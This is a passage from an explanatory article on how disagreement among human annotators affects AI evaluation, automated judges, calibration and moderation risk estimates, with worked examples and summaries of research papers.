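For the reply, the correction depends on how consistent each person is. If everyone wavers and says "safe" 60% of the time, f is 0.4 and the corrected share for "safe" is 100%. If 60% of people always say "safe" and the rest never do, f is 0 and the share stays at 60%. Gordon and colleagues' main dataset, 1.8 million online comments that the Google unit Jigsaw had people rate for toxicity, lies between these extremes. On comments that 55% to 60% of annotators called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29% of the time, so the correction changes a 60 to 40 split to about 65 to 35.

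The table shows the results for an imaginary model that always gives the majority's answer and so gets a perfect score against voted labels.

| Task | Score against all individual labels | Score against primary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments (ROC AUC) | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Credibility of articles (accuracy) | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages (accuracy) | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Objects in small photographs (accuracy) | 90.1% | 91.1% |
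| Meaning of a word in a sentence (accuracy) | 98.7% | 99.7% |

ROC AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen toxic example above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A toxicity model of the time scored 0.97 against voted labels but only 0.73 against primary labels.

That model is long out of date, but a newer one would face the same limits on accuracy on the same data, because those limits come from the people rather than the model. For toxicity, however, a model could score above the reported ROC AUC of 0.73 by ranking comments by how many people object to them. Gordon and colleagues describe 0.73 as the highest score any classifier could get, but their hypothetical model answers only yes or no, while ROC AUC measures how well a model ranks comments.

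The correction is also only as accurate as the estimate of f. Three of the five datasets had no repeated labels, so for those Gordon and colleagues estimated f from how well other people's labels predict a given person's. On the toxicity data, where they could use both methods, this one gave a score of 0.81 instead of 0.73. The low score for credibility also depends on this method, and comes from only 26 crowdworkers and 50 articles. To check the correction directly, they used 2,662 cases in which someone had labelled the same comment at least three times. It closed only 27% of the gap between the original accuracy and the accuracy measured against people's most frequent labels, and only 36% of the equivalent gap in ROC AUC.

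Gordon and colleagues prefer this approach over comparing distributions. A model that exactly predicts a 60 to 40 split over a comment would get a perfect score for its distribution, but at least 40% of people would disagree with whatever a platform did about the comment.

### Many items or many annotators

Measuring individual agreement takes more labels per item, and budgets are limited. With 5,000 labels, developers could get one label for each of 5,000 items, or 40 labels for each of 125. Spreading the labels over more items makes the result depend less on which items were chosen but more on who rated each one.

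*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) builds on three earlier studies by teams that included researchers from Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology. Wein and colleagues released software in 2023 that simulates human raters and two models to estimate how reliably a test can tell the models apart. Homan's team used it on seven datasets and found that, for numerical ratings, collecting more labels per item often helps more than adding items. An earlier study by Pandita's team found the same for categorical labels in five datasets, and concluded that 1,000 labels or fewer in total can be enough if each item has more than ten.

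All three studies treated the labels on different items as independent, although in most datasets each person rates many items. The new study drops this assumption. Its simulation works as follows:

1. Draw items and annotators at random from a real dataset. Their labels are the reference.
2. Draw new annotators for the same items. Their labels stand in for a perfect model, one whose answers follow the same distribution as people's.
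3. Draw annotators again, but change a fixed share of their labels at random. These labels stand in for a slightly damaged model.
4. Score both models against the reference and record the difference.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times, then do the same with the two models' answers shuffled together, so that neither is better.

The p-value is the share of differences from the shuffled data that are larger than those from the real comparison. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant. The perfect model really is better, so a good test should produce a low p-value.

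Pandita and colleagues used 5,000 labels on the 350 DICES conversations and changed 30% of the damaged model's answers. The p-value for accuracy was 0.019 when they drew new annotators for every conversation and 0.045 when they kept the same annotators throughout, as a real project would. If a draw includes several strict people who rate every conversation, the whole reference shifts towards "unsafe", which can favour one model by chance. Drawing new annotators for each conversation mostly cancels out this effect.

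Both values are below 0.05, so the conclusion would be the same here, but it changes when the models are closer. With 20% of answers changed, accuracy reached significance at 25,000 labels when the researchers ignored who had rated what, but did not reach it even at 50,000 when they took this into account.

The next table gives the smallest number of labels that produced a significant result on DICES with the same annotators throughout.

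| Measure | 30% of answers changed | 20% of answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5,000 (40 per item) | Not reached at 50,000 |
| F1 score | 2,500 (40 per item) | 50,000 (100 per item) |
| Average difference between label shares | 1,000 (100 per item) | 2,500 (100 per item) |
| Jensen-Shannon distance between distributions | 1,000 (100 per item) | 2,500 (100 per item) |

The two measures that compare whole distributions need many labels per item but far fewer in total. With new annotators for every item, 40 per item was sometimes enough. Suppose 80% of people call a reply safe, and a damaged model replaces 30% of its answers with coin flips. Its share of "safe" answers falls to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 71%. The most common answer is still "safe", so accuracy doesn't change. The damage shifts the shares on nearly every item but changes the most common answer on only a few, so developers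 need many items to detect it through accuracy.

Detecting that shift requires large panels of annotators. If the reference and the model each had five labels, their "safe" shares would differ by an average of 19 percentage points for the perfect model, through chance alone, and 22 points for the damaged model. With 100 labels each, the average differences would be about 5 and 9 points, which are much easier to tell apart.

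A good test may need more than the ten items that 1,000 labels cover at 100 per item. The simulation spreads the damage randomly over all items, so any ten will reveal it. But real models tend to fail on particular kinds of items, such as sarcasm or an unfamiliar dialect, and a test of ten replies may not include any of these.

One result appears to favour the opposite strategy. On a set of social media comments with five raters each, accuracy reached significance with the fewest labels in total when each comment had only one. But Pandita and colleagues got a similar pattern from DICES after cutting it to five raters, so the small pool may explain the result. The social media comments also came in batches of 20, each rated by the same people. Taking the batches into account raised the number of labels needed for accuracy to reach significance from 500 to 2,500.

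### Choosing an automated judge

Because human rating is slow and expensive, developers increasingly have one language model rate another's output, a practice called "LLM-as-a-judge". To choose a judge, they usually collect several human ratings for each item in a sample, combine them into one label per item by vote, and pick the model that matches those labels most often. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this method can select the wrong judge when more than one rating is defensible.

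The problem comes from making raters choose a single answer. Suppose all the raters think a reply could reasonably be called either safe or unsafe, but say "safe" when forced to choose. Judge X also marks both answers as reasonable, but picks "unsafe" when forced to choose. Judge Y marks only "safe" as reasonable. On forced choices, Y always agrees with the raters and X never does. But a developer who wants to catch every reply that people could reasonably call unsafe needs X.

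Guerdan and colleagues tested this on 11 rating tasks, including the fluency of summaries and the toxicity of comments, with nine commercial models as judges. They asked each judge for a single answer and for its *response set*, meaning every answer it rated as reasonable. For each measure of agreement with people, they took the judge that scored best and tested it on two practical jobs, filtering out undesirable outputs and estimating how common a property is. Judges selected using standard measures performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, reported a figure of 34%, based on five models and toxicity ratings.

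On fluency, for example, one measure based on KL divergence favoured GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. Using that model as the judge instead of the best one would have added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. The judges also handled doubtful cases differently. When a judge rated a summary as not fluent, the chance that it would also have accepted "fluent" ranged from 10% to 53%, depending on the judge.

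Guerdan and colleagues simulated part of the human data. The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers assumed various rates at which people would also have accepted the other answer, using the range they had measured in the models. The results therefore show how badly the usual check can fail, but not how often it fails with real people. The method also assumes that everyone who is torn between two answers settles on one in the same way, which may not hold if some groups lean towards "unsafe" when in doubt.

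The remedies take little enough effort to be worth trying anyway. Developers can add a "maybe" option and define when to use it, or let raters select every answer they find reasonable, called a response set. If they already have forced choices, it helps to collect a small extra sample that records both a forced choice and a response set. In the experiment, 100 such ratings worked almost as well as response sets for all the data. If collecting more ratings is impossible, comparing the full distribution of forced choices is usually better than comparing voted labels.

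An automated judge's ratings also form a distribution. A model might assign a 40% probability to a rating of 3 out of 5, 35% to a 4 and 25% to a 5. Its most likely rating is 3, but its average rating is 3.85. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the average consistently works better than the most likely rating.

Many developers don't report how well their judges agree with other raters. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps, and found that 26 gave no measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Caban selected the papers partly to illustrate known problems, so the proportion may differ across the field. He also warns that if simulated users don't behave like real ones, judges can agree perfectly about their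 conversations and still measure the wrong thing.

### Whether model-made labels favour some groups

A language model that labels data in place of people could build one group's views into every label. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) tested for this in four datasets on toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. Three models (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash) each labelled the texts using three prompts, producing about 75,000 labels. Brown and colleagues then checked whether a human annotator's gender, race or education predicted agreement with the model.

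Differences in the models' agreement with each group of annotators were small and inconsistent, with probabilities of agreement ranging from 0.46 to 0.55. The models agreed more with white annotators on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white annotators in one of the toxicity datasets. Disagreement among annotators was by far the strongest predictor of how well the models matched them, since a single label can't match people who contradict each other. Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups is "not a substantial concern".

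That conclusion goes further than the data, because the study compared only two categories at a time, such as white and non-white. In DICES, South Asian and East Asian raters differed from White raters in opposite directions, so combining them into one "non-white" group could hide both differences. Averages over all texts can also hide a gap on the few texts that target a particular community. The results suggest that these models had no general tendency to side with white or male annotators, but developers who use a model to label content about a community should compare its labels with those of people from that community.

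### Whether models reproduce the spread of answers

Even a model that favours no group may give the same answer every time on a question that divides people. To test whether models can predict such divisions, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, combined 20 datasets of human answers to questions such as moral dilemmas, opinion surveys and ratings of jokes. They described a group of people to each of 45 models and had it predict what share of the group would choose each answer. The score for a question is

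100 × (1 − d / D),

where d is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. D is the average distance, over all questions in the dataset, between the actual shares and an even split. A perfect prediction scores 100, and always predicting an even split scores 0 on average. If D is 0.3, a model that predicts 95 to 5 scores 50 on a question that people split 80 to 20. If people split 60 to 40, the same prediction scores −17.

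The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Scores rose with model size, and among eight models they correlated at 0.94 with scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning. The models are from early 2025 or before, so current models would probably do better. But letting models reason for longer before answering made almost no difference.

The effect of *instruction tuning*, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, may be harder to overcome. Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after this training. It raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agree, but the gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew. The gain disappeared when annotation entropy reached about 0.8 of its maximum, which for two answers is a split of roughly 76 to 24. Above that level, tuning lowered scores. The chatbot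 reply has an entropy of 0.971, well within the range where scores fell. This is probably because the training rewards a model for concentrating on one good answer, as in the earlier example where reward training turned a 60% preference into 98%.

Models were also worse at predicting the answers of a specific group than those of a general population. The drop was largest for groups defined by how religious they are, at about 10 points, compared with about 1 point for men and women. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ a lot, so the drop would probably be smaller on typical questions.

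Bakshi, Wang and Shahid (2026), in *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference*, test separately whether models choose what people choose and whether they are divided when people are. A single score can mix up these two abilities. Ten volunteers saw 24 pairs of charts, each pair presenting the same data, and picked the better chart or said they liked both equally. Five models from 2025 or earlier made each choice ten times, with some randomness in their answers. The researchers measured agreement as the distance between the volunteers' and the model's distributions of choices. To compare certainty, they subtracted the entropy of the model's choices from that of the volunteers'.

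Ten answers are a noisy sample, so even a predictor with the right distribution would sometimes look more certain than the volunteers. Bakshi and colleagues calculated that this would happen on about 11 of the 24 pairs, and on 15 at most. The four strongest models were more certain than the volunteers on 21 to 24 pairs, typically by about 0.9 bits, which is almost the difference between an even split and a unanimous choice.

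Two of the pairs show why it helps to distinguish between the abilities. For charts of stock prices, only one volunteer picked the more cluttered chart, and the four models never did. For charts of video game sales, nine of the ten volunteers preferred a stacked area chart, while two Claude models chose a heat map in all ten runs. The volunteers barely disagreed about the video game charts, so predicting more disagreement wouldn't have fixed the Claude models' answers.

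The fifth model, Microsoft's small Phi-4 Multimodal, looked best on both measures. But it misidentified the chart type or didn't name one in 57% of its responses, so its answers seem to have varied because it misread the charts. A model that answers at random can look well matched to a divided group, so similar entropy is evidence of a match only if the model can also do the task.

The comparison also has a weakness that a larger panel would not fix. Ten people answering once each show how people differ from one another, while one model answering ten times shows how consistent it is with itself. A single volunteer asked ten times might also have picked the same chart every time. SimBench avoids this problem by having models state the expected shares directly. The chart study therefore shows that developers can't recover the range of human opinion by running one judge repeatedly, but the same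 models might have predicted the split better if asked for it. (The next section discusses how well a model's stated confidence matches such splits.)

### When one label per item is enough

A test with one label per item works well when nearly everyone gives the same answer. In Gordon and colleagues' data on word meanings, individual labels matched the majority 98.7% of the time before any correction, so taking the majority answer discarded almost no disagreement. A single label also works when something other than opinion settles the answer, such as a later diagnosis or whether a program runs correctly. The label should then come from that evidence where possible, and from a vote only when the evidence is unavailable.

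A single label is also appropriate when developers want to know how well a model applies a written policy. Detailed guidelines can bring annotators close to full agreement, as they did in Röttger and colleagues' experiment. The score then measures how closely the model follows the policy, not how many users would agree with the policy.

Labels decided by vote can still rank two models correctly when both scores are too high, provided the models differ mainly on items that people agree about. If the models differ mainly on contested items, the ranking depends on who was on the panel.

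Developers can estimate how much annotator disagreement limits a model's score before they build a full test. Gordon and colleagues point out that estimating the best possible agreement takes far less data than training a model, and suggest that 1,000 items with several labels each would be enough. Suppose such a pilot shows that people agree with the majority's answer 80% of the time and with the current model's answers 78% of the time. A better model could then gain at most two percentage points, so the developers would achieve more by rewriting the question or deciding whose answer the system should follow.

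## What disagreement does to measured confidence

Many systems act on a model's confidence as well as its answer. A company might show users a chatbot's reply automatically if a safety model is at least 90% confident that the reply is safe, and send every other reply to a moderator. *Calibration* is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. When people disagree about whether a reply is safe, being right could mean agreeing with the majority vote or with a particular person, and measured calibration can be very different under these two definitions.

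### Five points off, or thirty-five

The usual measure is *expected calibration error*. Developers sort items into bins by the model's confidence in its top answer, such as 90% to 100%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the model's accuracy there:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of items in bin b and N is the total number of items, so fuller bins count for more.

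Suppose a test has 100 replies that each split the public 60 to 40, like the one in the running example, and a model is 95% confident that each is safe. All 100 fall into one bin. The public's majority vote is "safe" every time, so the model's accuracy is 100% and its error is 5 percentage points, because it is slightly underconfident. If developers instead compare each answer with the label of one randomly chosen person, accuracy is about 60% and the error is about 35 points, this time because the model is overconfident.

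*Temperature scaling*, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2017, is a simple and popular correction. A classifier gives each label a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature T, before the conversion. With two labels, this raises the odds to the power 1/T. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. A temperature of 2 reduces those odds to 4.4 to 1, or 81%, while a temperature of 0.5 increases them to 361 to 1, or 99.7%. Lowering the model's confidence from 95% to 60% would take a temperature of about 7.3.

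Temperature scaling never changes which label gets the highest probability, so accuracy stays the same. Developers choose the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy on a separate set of labelled items. The labels in that set therefore determine whether confidence goes up or down.

### A perfect copy of people fails the test

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that calibration against the majority label makes no sense for contested items. They imagine a classifier that predicts exactly the share of people who would choose each label. For each of the 100 replies above, it would be 60% confident in "safe". Its top answer would always match the majority label, so its calibration error would be 40 points, compared with 5 for the model that is 95% confident. The classifier could reduce this error only by overstating the share of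 people who would choose "safe".

The test used one part of ChaosNLI, a language-inference dataset with 100 labels per item. The perfect copy had a calibration error of 0.25, compared with 0.14 for RoBERTa, an ordinary language model trained for the task. The copy's error is the gap between 100% and the average size of the majority, so the majority averaged about 75%.

Baan and colleagues instead compare the model's probabilities with people's shares on each item. Their distance, which SimBench also uses, is half the sum of the absolute differences. A model that is 95% confident in the chatbot reply has a distance of ½ × (0.35 + 0.35) = 0.35, and one that matches people's shares exactly has a distance of 0. The researchers also compare the model's entropy with people's and check whether the model ranks the labels in the same order as people do. RoBERTa's top answer matched the vote on 74%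 of items, but its full ranking matched people's on only 62%.

Temperature scaling looked much less effective when measured by the item-by-item distance. A temperature of 2 cut RoBERTa's usual calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average distance from people's shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The model was badly wrong about people on fewer items, but it was also almost exactly right on fewer. On average, it was less uncertain than people before the correction and more uncertain afterwards. Baan and colleagues chose the temperature that gave the lowest usual error on the test items themselves, so that error could hardly have fallen further. A temperature chosen to match people might have reduced the distance somewhat more.

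The example of the perfect copy shows that the majority label is a bad reference, not that the binned measure is useless. Scored against a randomly chosen person's label, the perfect copy would have a calibration error of about zero. But the binned measure can still miss errors that cancel out across items. Suppose everyone agrees on half of the items and splits 60 to 40 on the other half. A model that picks the majority answer with 80% confidence on every item matches a random person's label 80% of the time, so its calibration error is zero, even though its confidence is 20 points off on each item. Only comparing the model's confidence with people's labels item by item reveals this, and that takes many labels per item.

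### Why votes leave the temperature too low

*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the binned measure but scores a model against labels drawn at random from each item's label distribution, averaging the results over 100 draws. The paper then examines what happens when developers choose the temperature using voted labels, as most do.

Suppose a model chooses between two labels and is 95% confident on every item. Its answers match the vote on 90% of items, but a randomly chosen person would agree with only 75% of them. The best temperature T for matching the vote is 1.34, which lowers the model's confidence to 90%, while the best for matching individual people is 2.68, which lowers it to 75%.

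The cause is the penalty on contested items. With a voted label as the target, the penalty keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in that label, as it does in training. Every item on which the model's top answer matches the vote therefore pushes the temperature down, even if 40% of people disagree, and only items on which the model contradicts the vote push it up. With people's labels as the target, an item that splits them 60 to 40 also pushes the temperature up whenever the model is more than 60% confident.

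Tao and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial dataset of points in three clusters. In the two outer clusters, all annotators agree. In the middle cluster, 70% choose one label and 30% another, so the voted label is always the first one. The researchers trained a small neural network on the voted labels, then tried three standard corrections on it, also using voted labels.

| Correction | Error against votes | Error against people |
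|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25% | 6.26% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.11% | 9.64% |
| Platt scaling | 0.68% | 9.70% |
| Histogram binning | 1.32% | 9.65% |

Each correction improved the score developers normally look at but made the model worse at predicting what people would say. The chosen temperature was 0.62, and temperatures below 1 raise the network's confidence. If about a third of the examples are in the middle cluster and the network is certain about all of them, it is 30 percentage points too confident on a third of the data, or 10 percentage points overall, which is consistent with the final error.

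Two theorems generalise the example under simplifying assumptions. In the first, voted labels lead to a lower temperature than label distributions do, provided that on contested items the model's confidence in the voted label exceeds the share of people who chose it. This condition is common, but a cautious model could violate it. In the second, error against people grows with annotation entropy, provided that the model is about equally confident on contested and clear items. Real models tend to be somewhat less confident on contested items, which would slow the growth or even cancel it. In the data that Tao and colleagues plotted, error rose with entropy for all three combinations of model and dataset.

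### Results on photographs and sentences

The real data came from ChaosNLI and from CIFAR-10H, the set of 10,000 small photographs also discussed in the section on training. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) reports that 2,571 people on Mechanical Turk sorted the CIFAR-10H photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, into ten categories such as cat, deer and truck. Each person labelled 200 photographs in about 15 minutes, or roughly 4.5 seconds per photograph, with instructions to be both quick and accurate. The dataset has 511,400 labels, about 51 per photograph. The researchers removed only the 14 people who scored below 75% on obvious photographs, so the data still include ordinary slips.

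The table shows the calibration error, measured against people's labels, of an image model (ResNet-50) and a language model (RoBERTa-Large) for each way Tao and colleagues chose the temperature.

| Labels used to choose the temperature | CIFAR-10H | ChaosNLI |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4.97% | 27.79% |
| Voted labels | 4.29% | 10.55% |
| Full label distributions | 1.51% | 3.22% |
| One random label per item | 1.45% | 2.82% |
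| Voted labels, softened by the model's own doubt | 1.57% | 4.16% |

Voted labels improved the match with people here, unlike in the artificial example. Both models started out so overconfident that even fitting to voted labels raised the temperature, though not by enough. For the photographs, the temperature was 2.03 with voted labels and 3.18 with label distributions.

More flexible corrections didn't solve the problem. Dirichlet calibration computes each label's new score from a weighted mix of all the old scores, while temperature scaling divides them all by the same number. With voted labels, Dirichlet calibration had errors of 4.46% and 11.55%, slightly worse than temperature scaling, but with label distributions its errors were 1.25% and 2.57%. This is good evidence that the choice of labels matters more than the choice of method.

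However, the gains are smaller than they appear in the table. Tao and colleagues also report the Brier score, which for each item adds up the squared differences between the model's probability for each label and the share of people who chose it. Replacing voted labels with label distributions improved the score only from 0.112 to 0.110 on the photographs and from 0.537 to 0.520 on ChaosNLI. The new temperature mostly corrected the average confidence. Because the same temperature applies to every item, a contested item and a clear one with the same raw scores still get the same confidence.

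The last row of the table describes a method for developers who have only the voted labels. It measures how much probability the model gives, on average, to labels other than the voted one, and spreads that amount evenly over all labels to make an artificial soft label. The method uses no information about how annotators disagreed, so it works only if that average happens to resemble their average disagreement. It did in most of the tests, but with one model for skin images the method raised the temperature to 3.98, when 2.68 would have been right, and the error fell only from 17.0% to 15.5%.

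The two medical datasets in the study, both of skin images, are weaker evidence because Tao and colleagues simulated the annotators, using published figures on how often dermatologists agree. They did this because the public release of the larger dataset doesn't include several doctors' opinions of each image. In the simulation for that dataset, 73% of dermatologists recognise a melanoma and 14% call it a mole, whether the melanoma is obvious or doubtful. The results show that the correction works if doctors disagree in this way, but not how overconfident a real diagnostic model is. The paper's headline reduction in error, 55% to 87% compared with ordinary temperature scaling, includes these datasets. On the two datasets with real annotators, the reduction was 71% to 84%.

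### Why one random label is enough

The one-label method keeps one label per item, chosen at random from those the annotators gave. Although it discards the other labels, it did as well as using the full label distributions, because developers are estimating only one number, the temperature, from thousands of items.

As the section on combining votes showed, if 1,000 replies each split the public 60 to 40 and one randomly chosen person labels each reply, the labels together come close to that split, with a typical error of 1.5 percentage points. If large panels label the replies by majority vote, the labels suggest near-complete agreement. The expected penalty is the same with random labels as with soft labels, as Gheibi and Ghazizadeh proved for training.

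On CIFAR-10H, Tao and colleagues repeated the random choice five times, using 5,000 photographs. The temperature averaged 3.17, compared with 3.18 for the full distributions, and typically varied by 0.04. In all eight combinations of model and dataset, the calibration error was within 0.6 percentage points of the result with full distributions.

Some cheap datasets are therefore better than expensive ones for correcting a model's average confidence. If developers show each item to one person, chosen at random from the relevant population, the resulting labels can correct it, while a dataset that stores only the outcome of a five-person vote can't. Each label must be that person's own answer. If a supervisor has corrected it, or if one strict annotator supplied all the labels, the temperature will fit the supervisor's or annotator's answers instead of the population's.

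One label per item is enough to check a model's confidence only on average. To find out whether the model is confident about the right items, developers still need a test set with many labels per item.

### Do models hesitate where people divide?

Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, asked whether models are less confident about items that people disagree on. They trained eight image models from three families on two tasks, classifying the CIFAR-10H photographs and identifying the emotions on faces in FER+. In FER+, up to ten people say which of eight emotions each face shows, and the test set has 3,572 faces.

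On 50.4% of the photographs and 33.5% of the faces, all eight models gave the same answer although the annotators disagreed. Individual models' uncertainty correlated with the entropy of the annotators' labels at only 0.24 to 0.35 for photographs and 0.41 to 0.55 for faces. Singh and Pakrashi conclude that a model's uncertainty does not reliably identify the items that people find ambiguous.

The 50.4% is much less alarming than it sounds. A photograph counts as dividing people if even one of its roughly 51 labels differs from the rest. If every annotator saw the right answer but clicked the wrong button 2% of the time, all 51 would agree on only

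0.98⁵¹ = 36%

of photographs. That is almost exactly the share on which they did agree (35.7%). A slip rate of 2% is plausible for people who spend about 4.5 seconds on each photograph. Eight people with the same slip rate would all agree on 0.98⁸ = 85% of photographs, close to the 83.5% on which the eight models agreed. Much of the contrast between divided people and united models could therefore come from comparing a group of 51 with a group of 8.

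The entropy figures also suggest that stray labels are common. On the paper's scale of 0 to 1, one odd label among 51 gives an entropy of 0.042. The average over all photographs was 0.075, and most photographs with any disagreement were well below that. Random slips at a rate of 2% would produce an average of only about 0.04, so some photographs do confuse people, especially those of cats and deer, but probably far fewer than half. The models' confidence was also well founded. On the 5,044 photographs where only the people were divided, most of the models gave the reference label in all but 8 cases.

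The result for faces is stronger. With ten labels per face, a slip rate of 2% would leave about 82% of faces without any disagreement, but only 28% had none. Carelessness alone would explain that only if the slip rate were about 12%. Models were also less sensitive to the disagreement than a company using a confidence threshold would want. Their average confidence exceeded 95% on about half of the faces. The annotators' entropy on those faces averaged 0.156, compared with 0.247 for the whole test set, so the threshold removed only some of the contested faces.

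Even for faces, models agreed with each other more often when people did. All eight models agreed on 81% of the faces that people agreed on, but on only 46% of those that divided people. For photographs, the figures were 93% and 78%. The correlations are hard to judge without knowing the highest value possible, because no model can predict annotators' random mistakes. Researchers could estimate that maximum by splitting the annotators in half and checking how well one half's disagreement predicts the other's, as Sirotkina did with political images.

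Both image studies used models that are small by current standards. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) includes a small test of newer language models. In one of its 18 tasks, models judged the politeness of 498 requests, each of which five people had scored from 1 to 25. Five of the six models wrote their confidence as a number from 0 to 100. The sixth, a commercial model called Jev, returns probabilities and a confidence score instead of text.

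If a model's confidence reflected human disagreement, it would fall as the five scores spread out, and the correlation would be negative. None of the six models showed this pattern. The strongest correlation was 0.14, for Claude Opus 5, and the only two that were statistically significant were positive, so those models were slightly more confident about requests that people disagreed on. Opus 5 was also the best calibrated by the usual measure, which used a single reference label for each item, with a median error of 6.6 percentage points over the 15 main tasks. A model can therefore be well calibrated by that measure even if its confidence doesn't fall on items that people disagree about.

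This result comes from one task, and five scores give only a rough estimate of how much people disagree about a request. Scores can also differ when people agree on the label, for example if everyone finds a request polite but some people use higher numbers. A wider test could give a different result, but the correlations are so close to zero that developers shouldn't assume a newer model's confidence reflects how much people disagree.

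Researchers could directly ask a model what share of people would call a text polite, which is different from asking how sure it is that the text is polite. A model may report 95% confidence because it has applied a definition correctly, while predicting that many people would disagree. Hu and colleagues asked models to estimate such shares in SimBench, with modest results for models from early 2025.

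### A share of votes is not the probability of a fact

All these studies judge a model's confidence against the distribution of people's labels. If 60% of people call a reply safe, there is a 60% chance that a randomly chosen person will call it safe. For a question of fact, the chance that a person agrees with an answer can be very different from the chance that the answer is true.

Suppose half of a set of blurred photographs show cats and half show dogs, and each viewer independently names the right animal 60% of the time. If 60 of 100 viewers say "cat" and 40 say "dog", the odds that the animal is a cat are

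(0.6 / 0.4)^(60 − 40) = 1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,300 to 1.

The share of votes is 60%, but the probability of a cat is over 99.9%. If only five people had looked and three had said "cat", the odds would be 1.5 to 1, and the probability would also be 60%. So the same share of votes can justify very different levels of confidence, depending on how many people voted.

Real viewers don't make mistakes independently, because a misleading shadow can fool many of them in the same way. If viewers share a misconception, even an answer chosen by 93% of them can be wrong. How strongly a vote share supports an answer therefore depends on how people make mistakes.

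Peterson and colleagues make the best case for using vote shares even for facts. They argue that a tiny photograph may not contain enough information to settle what it shows, and that people's confusion is a good guide to how much is missing. Their results partly support this. Even when scored against the photographs' ordinary single labels, image models trained on vote shares had lower cross-entropy than models trained on single labels (0.5 compared with 0.7), and the improvement was larger on unfamiliar images (1.8 compared with 2.9). The models trained on vote shares were much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. Vote shares evidently contain useful information about the facts, but the share for "cat" doesn't necessarily equal the probability of a cat.

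Two examples from ChaosNLI, which Baan and colleagues reproduce, show how much disagreement over a label can differ from uncertainty about the facts. In the first, an elderly woman crafts a design on a loom, and annotators judged whether it follows that she is sewing. Of the 100 annotators, 35 said that it does, 34 that it contradicts the text and 31 neither. Someone who knows that looms are for weaving has a reason to favour "contradiction", so some of the disagreement may come from a lack of knowledge, or from using "sewing" loosely. In the second, a young girl plays with a Slinky, and annotators judged whether it follows that she is five years old. All 100 chose "neutral", although none of them knew her age.

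### Which questions call for people's spread

A model's confidence should match the spread of people's answers when the question is about people. If a company wants to know how many users will find a reply offensive, and 40% of them would, the model should predict 40%. The same is true of how readers commonly understand a sentence, which of two designs they prefer, or whether a reply is contested enough to need a moderator. In the offensiveness example, a model with 95% confidence in "safe" is factually wrong, because 40% of the people it is supposed to describe disagree.

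Even then, the confidence is correct only for the population that supplied the labels, as Baan and colleagues acknowledge. In the running example, 60% of the public would call the reply safe, but this includes only 20% of the community it concerns and 70% of everyone else. If a model is perfectly calibrated for the public, its confidence in "safe" is 40 points too high for that community and 10 points too low for everyone else.

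When a question's answer doesn't depend on opinion, matching the spread of annotators' answers would make a model wrongly unsure. If 30% of annotators thought Sydney was the capital of Australia, a model that matched them would be only 70% confident in Canberra. Copying a 2% rate of misclicks would be just as wrong. On such questions, confidence should be judged, like accuracy, against the evidence that settles the answer.

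Medicine is harder because the evidence often arrives late or never. Tao and colleagues motivate their work with a radiologist who sees a confidence of 90% and orders fewer follow-up tests. That radiologist wants to know the chance that the patient has cancer, and the correction provides the chance that a colleague would say so. In their simulation of skin diagnoses, even a model that recognised every melanoma perfectly would have to lower its confidence to 73%, because 27% of the simulated dermatologists get melanomas wrong. When no tissue test or later diagnosis is available, doctors' disagreement is a useful warning, but its size is not the patient's risk. (The next section looks at prediction sets in dermatology, which raise the same problem.)

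A written content policy falls between the two. A model's confidence in applying one should be judged against how people who know the policy apply it. If the policy clearly permits the chatbot's reply, the model can reasonably be 95% confident in "safe", even though 40% of the public would object. If the policy is vague and trained moderators also split 60 to 40, that confidence is too high.

A single confidence score can't measure both policy compliance and public opinion, so a safety model could report two numbers, such as 95% confidence that a reply complies with the company's policy and an estimate that 60% of the public would call it safe. The company would then know which number it was acting on when it published the reply, sent it to a moderator or reconsidered the policy.

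## What disagreement does to measured risk

Risk here means expected cost: the chance of a harm multiplied by how bad the harm would be. A company that must publish or block a chatbot's reply can make two mistakes. It can publish a harmful reply (a missed harm) or block a harmless one (a needless block). Suppose a missed harm costs four times as much as a needless block, and p is the chance that the reply is harmful. On average, publishing costs 4p and blocking costs 1 − p, so blocking is cheaper when

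4p > 1 − p, or p > 1 / (1 + 4) = 20%.

In the running example, the company could take p from the voted label or from the share of people who call the reply unsafe.

| Source of the estimate | Chance of harm | Cost of publishing | Cost of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voted label | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| Whole public | 40% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
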